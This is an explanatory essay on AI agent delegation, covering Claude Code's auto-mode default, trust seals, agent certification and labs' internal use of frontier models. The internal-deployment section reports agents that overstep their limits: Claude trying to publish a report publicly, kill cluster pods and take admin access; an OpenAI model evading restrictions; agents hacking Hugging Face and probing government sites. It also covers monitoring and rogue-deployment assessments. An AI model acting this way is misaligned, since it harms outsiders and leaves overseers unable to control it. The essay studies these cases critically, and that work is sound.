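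The stakes of auto mode are far lower than Armageddon, but it does let agents attempt longer and more ambitious tasks before something goes wrong. The argument is weak for everyday accidents, which are frequent and survivable, so their total damage matters more than the first accident. If auto mode cuts the number of misses to about an eighth, the average miss has to do about eight times as much damage to cancel the gain. For a loss that a company couldn't recover from, such as the only copy of its customer database, the first failure could matter more than all the others together. Sandboxes and backups limit the damage however much the agent is doing, while a classifier on its own mainly makes failures less frequent.

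### What the new default changed

Anthropic could make auto mode the default without first persuading users that it was safe. It published its evidence on 7 August, and outsiders had a week to examine it before the default changed. Users who had never chosen a mode saw a notice and then started in auto mode. Those who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch. Anyone could return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut.

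Vonk (2026) had already switched to auto mode by choice in June. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, he observed that a default differs from a choice because it also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

Many Claude Code users had probably stayed in manual mode out of inertia, like the ChatGPT users who never tried its thinking models. If a new default is enough to make someone delegate, reluctance wasn't stopping them. Any protection manual approval gave these users didn't depend on their being worried, so Anthropic could remove it without persuading anyone.

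The change also affected users unevenly. People who had made bypass mode their default had the most to gain from an automated reviewer, but they were at most asked whether to switch. The new default moved people in manual mode to auto mode unless they had set manual mode themselves. Anthropic's engineers had written in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt, but the new default treated them the same as people who clicked "allow" without looking.

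Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article go further. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. This is the most useful kind of reluctance, because it is specific to actions that could do serious harm. But they are engineers who know what to worry about, and a user who has never heard of manual mode won't know when to switch to it.

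That matters more now that the default covers other Claude apps, where more users are presumably not programmers. Anthropic says the data it published in August are specifically about Claude Code. Yan's participants reviewed everyday tasks, not code, and refused about 60% of the overreach, so auto mode may have less of an advantage in those apps. The share of users who go back to manual approval would show how many had been reluctant all along, but no such figure seems to be public.

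## Selling confidence: adoption advice, trust seals and agent certificates

Anthropic could change a default without persuading anyone, but most companies that sell agents have to persuade customers who can refuse. Some of their methods make agents safer or help customers judge how safe an agent is, while others only make customers less worried. Customers can rarely tell the two kinds apart, so a company may choose whichever is cheaper.

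### The Wharton Blueprint

*The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* (2026) is a free guide that collects many of these methods. Wharton Human-AI Research, a group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, published it in April with Science Says, which summarises academic research for businesses. Its premise is that agents already work and that "the main barriers to adoption are now psychological". It divides these barriers into perceived competence, trust and delegation of control. Perceived competence means the user's "subjective belief" that an agent can do the job, as opposed to the agent's technical ability.

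Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor who co-directs the group, describes the uncomfortable decisions users face, such as whether to give an agent sensitive files or let it make payments. He says agents struggle to deliver real value without such permissions. That is probably true, but the same permissions let an agent do serious damage. The guide therefore tries to reduce users' reluctance where that reluctance is most likely to prevent harm.

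Science Says' *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption*, the post that announced the guide, calls users' doubts "legitimate" and says they slow adoption. One of its examples is a traveller who wonders if an agent will book a bad hotel. A developer can remove this doubt by making the agent better at choosing hotels, but a marketing department may be able to remove it without changing the agent.

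A simple way to sort the guide's advice is to ask whether it would work just as well for an agent that often makes serious mistakes.

| Advice | What it does for safety |
|---|---|
| State the agent's limits and show where it fails | Helps users decide what not to delegate |
| Show where users can edit, pause, stop or reverse actions | Limits damage, if the controls work |
| Require approvals | Stops dangerous actions, if users read the requests |
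| Keep people attentive, especially when the stakes are high | Helps users catch mistakes |
| Explain the agent's process in detail | Helps if the explanation is accurate and users can check it |
| Show successful outcomes | Informs users only if they see the failures too |
| Pair the agent with a credible human expert | Helps if the expert really checks the work |
| Give the agent a name | Nothing |
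| Label it "learning" or "improving" | Nothing |
| Use precise numbers even where rounded ones seem easier | Nothing, and may suggest accuracy the agent lacks |
| Point to full inboxes and approaching deadlines | Nothing, and users in a hurry check less |

Much of this is good advice, and being honest about an agent's limits can also help sell it. Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology*, which summarizes a webinar about the guide, recommends telling people in advance what an agent can't do, because doubts about its accuracy or its access to data quickly erode trust. But the seller still decides which limits to mention.

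According to the guide, creating a sense of ownership, for example by naming the agent, can increase adoption by up to 20%. Naming an agent doesn't make it less likely to take a dangerous action, such as deleting a file, so if people delegated 20% more and nothing else changed, expected harm would also rise by 20%. To cancel that out, the developer would have to reduce the rate of dangerous actions by a sixth. The 20% is a best case, though, and an increase in adoption isn't quite the same as an increase in delegated actions.

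The advice about deadlines seems the worst. Someone with 300 unread emails has a good reason to want help but little time to check the agent's work, like the rushed practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed. The webinar summary warns that as agents become more accurate, people have less incentive to check them carefully. Reminding people that they are late gives them another reason not to check, which works against the guide's own advice to keep them attentive.

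Solis, who contributed to the guide for ServiceNow, says executives from Google, Zapier and Workato also contributed. All four companies sell agents or software for building them. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it may help explain why the guide focuses on getting people to use agents and has little on which ones they should use.

### How people lose trust in an algorithm

Sellers have a problem, because people sometimes reject a machine that outperforms them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used real applications to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

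One group practised by making predictions about 15 students and learned the right answer after each one. Another group saw only the model's predictions and the right answers, a third saw both their own predictions and the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students.

The model predicted the students' real results clearly better than people did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen neither set of predictions and 2.63 among those who had seen both. People's own mistakes didn't significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

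Distrusting the model cost participants money. On average, they would have earned $1.78 by relying on it and $1.38 by relying on themselves. The pattern was the same in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

These results partly support the idea that reluctance responds to evidence, since people withdrew their trust after seeing failures. But people judged the model against perfection rather than against their own judgement, which was worse. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this was disuse. The results also give sellers a reason to hide mistakes, because people trusted the model more before they had seen it perform.

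This seems to contradict the experiments in which radiologists and computer users trusted a machine too much. Feedback may explain the difference. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every practice prediction, so they couldn't miss the model's errors. The radiologists had to find the errors themselves, and so does someone who approves an agent's actions. People may judge a machine too harshly for the errors they see and still miss most of the others. If so, an agent whose mistakes stay hidden will get more trust than one that reports them.

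### A little control goes a long way

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions. Participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, from the 1st to the 100th percentile. They could use a model after learning that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some who chose the model had to accept its predictions unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. The first experiment had 288 participants and the second had 816.

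| What people could do to the model's predictions | Share who chose it, first experiment | Share who chose it, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to two percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 68%. The model was usually off by much more than that, and people who had this option changed its predictions by only 1.33 percentiles on average. The amount of control made hardly any difference, as long as people had some.

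In a third experiment, with 818 people, the option to adjust the model also raised people's opinion of it. When they later chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. Some of this gap may arise because the second group had made no predictions of their own, so they got no feedback on how badly they would have done. But if the result carries over to agents, people who start with a small amount of control will be more willing to give up control later.

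Using the model more helped in these experiments because it was more accurate than the people. In the second round, participants who could adjust its estimates by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, while those who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5. But participants couldn't inspect the model before choosing it, and letting people adjust a somewhat worse model would probably help to sell that one too. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that people might not accept an algorithm that was far less accurate.

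Their follow-up work also suggests that "algorithm aversion" is partly a misnomer. About 2,000 people could use predictions from either a model or another person, both with the same stated average error. When people were allowed to make small adjustments, use of the model rose from 46% to 69%, and use of the other person's predictions rose from 21% to 41%. People wanted some control over the predictions from either source, and they preferred the model with or without that control.

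A permission prompt gives real control to users who read it, but it may also reassure users who don't, since people can feel in control without being safe, as in Yan's experiment. The Wharton Blueprint's advice that agents ask for approval could therefore increase use even if the approvals stop almost no harmful actions.

### Why confidence is cheaper than safety

A buyer can try an agent for an afternoon and come away confident without learning how often it leaks data, because a leak may happen only once in 10,000 tasks. Economists have studied this kind of problem since George Akerlof's work on used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers have less reason to offer it.

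Suppose an agent company has 1,000 customers who each pay $1,000 a year and together suffer 100 serious accidents a year. The company has $100,000 to spend on either better testing or a more reassuring design. Better testing would halve the accidents but attract no new customers, because customers can't see the improvement. The more reassuring design would bring in 200 customers.

| Spending | Extra revenue per year | Accidents per year |
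|---|---|---|
| Better testing | $0 | 50 |
| More reassuring design | $200,000 | 120 |

The company earns more from the design under which its customers have more than twice as many accidents. A product name, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can be an even cheaper way to raise customers' confidence.

Safety is profitable in the long run, since customers who have accidents leave, sue and warn others. But rare accidents take years to affect a company's reputation. Careful competitors may also share the blame, just as drivers' distrust of one automated car tends to spread to other automated cars. A careless company therefore suffers only part of the damage from its accidents.

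An outside certifier could solve the problem by showing users how safe an agent is, but its customers are usually the companies it certifies.

### Web seals that marked the worse sites

Websites faced the same difficulty in the early 2000s. Shoppers couldn't tell which sites would sell their email addresses or install spyware, so companies began selling sites trust seals to display. The best known was TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year.

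Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust. He worked out that a seal should raise a shopper's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Otherwise, the shopper learns nothing from the seal or should become more suspicious.

To identify untrustworthy sites, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed any programs the site offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, the BBBOnLine privacy seal.

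| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, and 17 in 10,000 trustworthy ones did, so a shopper who saw it should have more than doubled her estimate of the risk. TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. This comparison addresses the possible objection that sites with seals tend to be complicated and so have more ways to fail an automatic test.

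This is called adverse selection. Dubious sites have more reason to apply for a seal because they may gain a lot from it, while reputable sites gain little. A strict certifier would turn dubious sites away, but TRUSTe relied largely on sites' descriptions of their own practices. Its rules also didn't restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

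The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that dubious sites then profited from it while users were slow to notice. His method assumes that the sites hadn't changed by the time SiteAdvisor tested them.

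TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. It also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named had left the programme and one had been on the list by mistake. It argued that SiteAdvisor tended to rate sites too harshly and was no authority on privacy.

The last point is partly fair, since a site can honestly disclose that it will send hundreds of emails and then send them. But a shopper who sees a trust badge is unlikely to know that it covers only the privacy policy. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, argued that if the badge and SiteAdvisor conflicted, most users would side with SiteAdvisor. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

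The evidence for the stricter seal is weaker than the table suggests. With only three bad sites, its advantage could be due to chance, and it disappeared among sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine had also issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. It closed the privacy programme to new applicants soon afterwards, while the seal that took less work to earn continued.

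### What agent companies publish about safety

Buyers have little published evidence about how safe agents are. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined public information about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. For 25 of them, they found no results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about tests by outsiders. Only four had a published safety report about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. A report on the model can miss risks from the agent's actions, because a model that refuses to write a harmful email may still forward a confidential one when it acts as an agent.

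Developers of more autonomous agents didn't reliably disclose more about safety. Nine of the 13 most autonomous agents had no published agent-specific safety evaluation, according to the AI Agent Index website. One example is Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks with little chance for the user to step in. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to hijack it with prompt injection.

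These figures cover only what companies publish, and some may test thoroughly but keep the results private. The figures are also about a year old, and Anthropic has since published its tests of auto mode. Still, unpublished tests can't help buyers choose. Staufer and colleagues also gave the companies four weeks to comment and correct the record, but only four of the 30 replied with anything substantial.

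Companies mentioned compliance with general security standards much more often, for 25 of the 30 agents. A common one is SOC 2, under which an auditor reports on how a company protects customer data. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling agents to businesses define safety mainly in terms of such standards. A SOC 2 report is useful, but it was not designed to cover what an agent does. A company can encrypt its customer records, restrict access to them and pass the audit, but its agent may still email those records to a stranger who planted an instruction on a web page.

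### The accusations against Delve

Even a general security report is only as reliable as the audit behind it. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, another security standard. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a further allegation that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. The original accusation, DeepDelver's *Delve*, also alleges that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures that nobody had put in place.

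According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, an audit that normally takes six to twelve months was supposed to take days with Delve. The accusers say 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo. Delve's chief executive replied that the source was a hacker, not a whistleblower. The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with the company, and a class action followed.

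These remain allegations. Nearly identical reports don't prove fraud, since software that fills in a template will copy its typos too. The important question is whether an auditor independently checked each company, and the chief executive didn't address that in the reply about how the documents got out. The accusations concern general security reports, not certificates for agents, but many agent companies offer such reports as evidence of safety, and customers can't easily tell how much checking went into them. IANS adds that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

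### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard specifically for agents, in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. It covers risks that SOC 2 leaves out, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) explains the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman was the first audit firm to join the scheme.

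1. AIUC and the company compare the agent and its documentation with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company fix what is missing.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and looks for problems such as leaked data, invented facts and unsafe use of tools.
4. An outside audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

Schellman says the tests involve thousands of scenarios drawn from real incidents, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. This is far more than TRUSTe did. The tests also address the biggest gap Staufer and colleagues found, because they examine the agent itself.

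In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser is worried because AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. AIUC also approves the auditors itself, whereas accredited bodies certify companies under ISO 42001, a complementary standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that needed good ratings paid the agencies that issued them.

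Companies that seek the certificate also have a lot of influence over it. They decide which agent to submit and which of its tools and data the audit covers. A company could certify a cautious customer-service agent and leave out the one that issues refunds. Companies also choose their auditor. Five other firms were already in the scheme when Sensiba joined, so an auditor known for strictness could lose business to the others.

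Schellman replies that it has no conflict of interest because it acts only as an independent assessor and sells no advice. That answers the worry about advice, but the firm still depends on clients who could choose another auditor. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, which is a better answer because a company can't avoid a difficult test by changing auditors. AIUC's own incentives therefore matter most.

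### Would an insurer be stricter?

AIUC's founders argue that insurance keeps them honest, because they lose money if a dangerous agent they certified causes a claim. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with a co-founder and an auditor, says this gives the tester "skin in the game". The insurance comes through the Lloyd's of London market.

This is a serious argument, and TRUSTe had nothing like it. If an insurer covers 20 agents, charges $50,000 a year for each and pays $1 million per claim, it collects $1 million a year, enough to pay one claim. This invented example shows which risks the insurer has reason to care about.

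| True chance of a claim, per agent per year | Expected payouts per year | Chance of a year with no claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000,000 | 12% |
| 2% | $400,000 | 67% |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 98% |

If the tests let through agents with a 10% risk, the insurer will probably find out within a year and lose a lot of money. It then has to improve the tests, raise the price or turn the worst agents away. Insurance should therefore work well against common accidents.

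But the insurer learns almost nothing from experience about rare disasters, because at 0.1% it would expect to wait 50 years for a claim. Its loss is also capped at $1 million. If an agent leaks medical records and causes $50 million of harm, the other $49 million falls on the agent's maker, its customers or the patients. A fault that affects many agents at once is a greater threat to an insurer, and it is a real possibility because most of the agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

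The incentive is also weaker if other insurers at Lloyd's bear most of the losses, because AIUC then has less at stake than the phrase suggests. And when a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC gets paid for the certificate but faces no claims.

Certification can do good even if the incentives are imperfect. A company that goes through the process may discover that nobody can switch its agent off, and fix that. Persuading people to trust a good agent seems valuable too, since Dietvorst's participants lost money by rejecting an algorithm that was more accurate than human forecasters.

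### What makes a certificate worth trusting

A certificate is useful to the extent that it gives buyers evidence that harm is rare, which someone other than the seller can check. The details below usually matter more than the name of the standard.

| | A certificate that verifies | A certificate that reassures |
|---|---|---|
| What the certifier examines | How the agent behaves, including under attack | Policies and the company's own statements |
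| What it covers | The version, tools and data the buyer will use | "The agent", or whatever the seller chose |
| What buyers can see | Test results, including failures | A badge |
| What happens when the agent changes | New tests | Nothing until the renewal date |
| Who pays for a wrong certificate | The certifier, at least in part | The buyer |

AIUC-1 is strongest on testing and retesting. It is weaker on coverage, and Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of its requirements on safety and harm to society. He advises buyers to find out exactly which agent and tools the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Anthropic's tests of auto mode, by contrast, include detailed failure rates, but Anthropic sells the product and designed most of the tests itself.

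A certificate that screens out some dangerous agents can still increase total harm if people rely on it too much. Suppose 20 of the 100 agents on sale are dangerous, and a certifier fails 10 of those and passes the other 90. A buyer who chooses a certified agent at random has an 11% chance of getting a dangerous one, down from 20%. But if the certificate also persuades buyers to delegate twice as much, expected harm rises by about 11%. To prevent an increase, the certifier would have to fail at least 12 of the 20 dangerous agents.

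A high pass rate wouldn't show that the certifier was lax. All 100 agents could pass because AIUC helped companies repair them before the test, or because companies learned only how to pass it, leaving the same 20 agents dangerous. Telling which had happened would require comparing how often certified and uncertified agents cause harm, as Edelman did for websites. No such comparison seems to be public yet.

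## AI companies that use their own strongest models first

A company has to win customers' confidence to sell them an agent, but it can use the agent itself without persuading anyone outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Customers can't refuse a model they haven't been offered, and they often don't know it exists. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS.

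The models that AI companies keep to themselves are their strongest. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

### Anthropic's own staff

Between August and December 2025, the average number of staff interventions per Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic counts this as further evidence of a deployment overhang.

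Anthropic says that interventions fell by 39% and the success rate doubled, but it doesn't give the starting success rate. Whether staff were right to step in less depends on that rate. If it rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell from 70% of tasks to 40%, a drop of 43%, so interventions fell about as fast as failures. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, and interventions fell much faster. The comparison is rough, because the interventions come from all sessions and the successes only from the hardest tasks. Claude also graded the tasks for difficulty and success, and a model's grades of its own work may be too high.

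By August 2026, auto mode was the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company, so a second model reviewed actions there too. Anthropic describes three actions that it blocked:

- Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips.
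- Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Each time, Claude then found a safer way or checked with the user. Anthropic chose these examples, and all three are successes, so they don't show how often the reviewer misses something. They do show that the agents had access that a customer's agent doesn't have, including the ability to end a training run at Anthropic.

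### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first figures from OpenAI were reassuring. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding sessions over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, or at most one in 20,000, and many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest alert level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, though this comparison can't reveal problems that both the monitor and employees missed.

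Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks. Most of the incidents it flagged came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or pursued a goal too aggressively, not from deliberate acts against the company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). An agent that deletes the wrong data by mistake does as much damage as one that does so deliberately, even if the finding is reassuring about the agents' motives.

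OpenAI's low alert rate did not predict how its next model would behave. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described some staff's use of an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case it published results on a public site after being told to post them only to the company's chat. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company suspended access, added tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

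A more serious incident became public the same month. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company that had no part in the work, to do better on a cybersecurity test. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that an unreleased model was involved. So internal use can harm outsiders, just as OpenClaw can harm people who never installed it.

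By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something problematic, in tests and in the real world. The total may be less alarming than it sounds, because some of the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour and most of the incidents had no known victim. The companies also run a huge number of tests, and a 2% failure rate across 500,000 runs, for example, would produce 10,000 incidents.

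### Is internal use safer?

OpenAI argues that its suspension of the long-running model shows the value of starting with limited internal use. A small group of users who knew the technology found faults that the tests had missed, and the company could end everyone's access at once. If it had released the model to customers first, they would have encountered the same faults with less monitoring. No one could have withdrawn OpenClaw from its users, because they run their own copies.

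A developer can also afford checks that customers might not pay for. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's newer monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Before that summer's incidents, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

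Monitoring of this kind is slower than a permission prompt. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour, long enough to delete a lot of data. Experts still need such checks because they become complacent too.

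AI agents may be riskier when companies use them internally. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. In the formula for expected harm, the missing safeguards raise the chance that an action is dangerous, and the extra access raises the damage. While a faulty agent in an online shop harms that shop and its customers, one that helps build the next model could affect everyone who later uses that model.

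Outsiders also learn much less about a model that a company uses only internally. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper note that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, competition may lead companies to release less of their best technology, which would leave outsiders with even less information.

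METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best outside look so far at how AI companies use their own strongest models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

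METR could publish its findings without the companies' approval, which is an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then dropped out. The companies could also remove non-public details about themselves. METR itself left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

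Using a model internally first is probably safer than releasing it to everyone immediately. It is harder to say whether internal use is safer than not using the model at all. That depends largely on whether the company stops when its staff find something wrong.

### Employees who doubt that their models are safe

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

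The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these doubts are at companies of this size. In the replies Axios printed, neither company denied the doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

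Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson rightly said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal-only use would protect customers from the model's mistakes, but the company's own agents would still use the model where mistakes can do the most damage. The company would also lose the complaints and outside tests that come with a public release.

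### Can staff slow their own company down?

Employees are better placed than customers to judge which models or kinds of access to distrust, because they have used the models and seen the incident reports. They are also hard to replace, so a company would struggle to ignore a large group of them who were reluctant to delegate.

An individual employee has much less power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code, so an engineer there who refused to use agents would have trouble keeping up with colleagues. The company could also give the work to someone more willing. Staff often like the models that worry outsiders, and a person can want a model for their own work even if they think it is too dangerous to release. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who called the model that OpenAI suspended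 a "well loved system" and said that taking it down set back the company's own progress.

There seems to be no public example of staff stopping a model's use by refusing to work with it. Company rules and management decisions have done more to limit use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in hacking. It paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold.

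These pauses reduced OpenAI's delegation of dangerous work. After the Hugging Face hack, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It gave priority to safety research as it moved work to more secure systems.

It is less clear whether OpenAI held the models back until they were shown to be safe, because it decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. thezvi praised OpenAI for suspending the long-running model but objected that staff got it back while it still tried to get round its limits. He argued that OpenAI had become better at catching these attempts without removing the tendency behind them. In September the company paused training of its most capable models, its second halt in three months, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents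 probed US government sites*.

The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Bad publicity may have contributed to the pause, since a company that sells products has a reputation to protect. If so, outsiders have some influence over internal use, but only after they find out about it.

Competition discourages long pauses. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents make a laboratory's research 50% faster. The laboratory would fall about five days behind a rival that kept using them if it stopped for two weeks, and four months behind if it stopped for a year. OpenAI says its new security standards have already brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A company can probably accept a delay of a few days, but it could lose its lead in four months, and waiting for proof of safety might take longer than that.

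A slowdown that applied to every company would remove much of this problem, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for one. President Trump rejected the idea in September. Condon quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

### Laws on internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* reported in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Since then, California has passed SB 53, New York has passed the RAISE Act, and the EU has approved a code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models. According to IAPS, all three require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared these rules and a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

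| Rules | What they require for internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 15 days | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition, and nobody independent checks the summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, registration of developers | The same gaps, and no protection for whistleblowers |
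| EU, AI Act and code of practice | A general safety and security framework, reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market, and the company judges which changes need a new assessment |
| US federal bill | Government may request code, data and models | No enforcement against systems used only inside a company |

The laws passed so far mostly require AI companies to describe how they use their models internally, but don't limit that use. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work inside the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. An AI regulator that receives a quarterly summary has to trust the company that wrote it, much as shoppers had to trust websites that described their own privacy practices to TRUSTe.

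Employees can check such a summary against what they see at work. SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger, so an engineer in California may be able to warn the state about a model even if she can't stop her company from using it.
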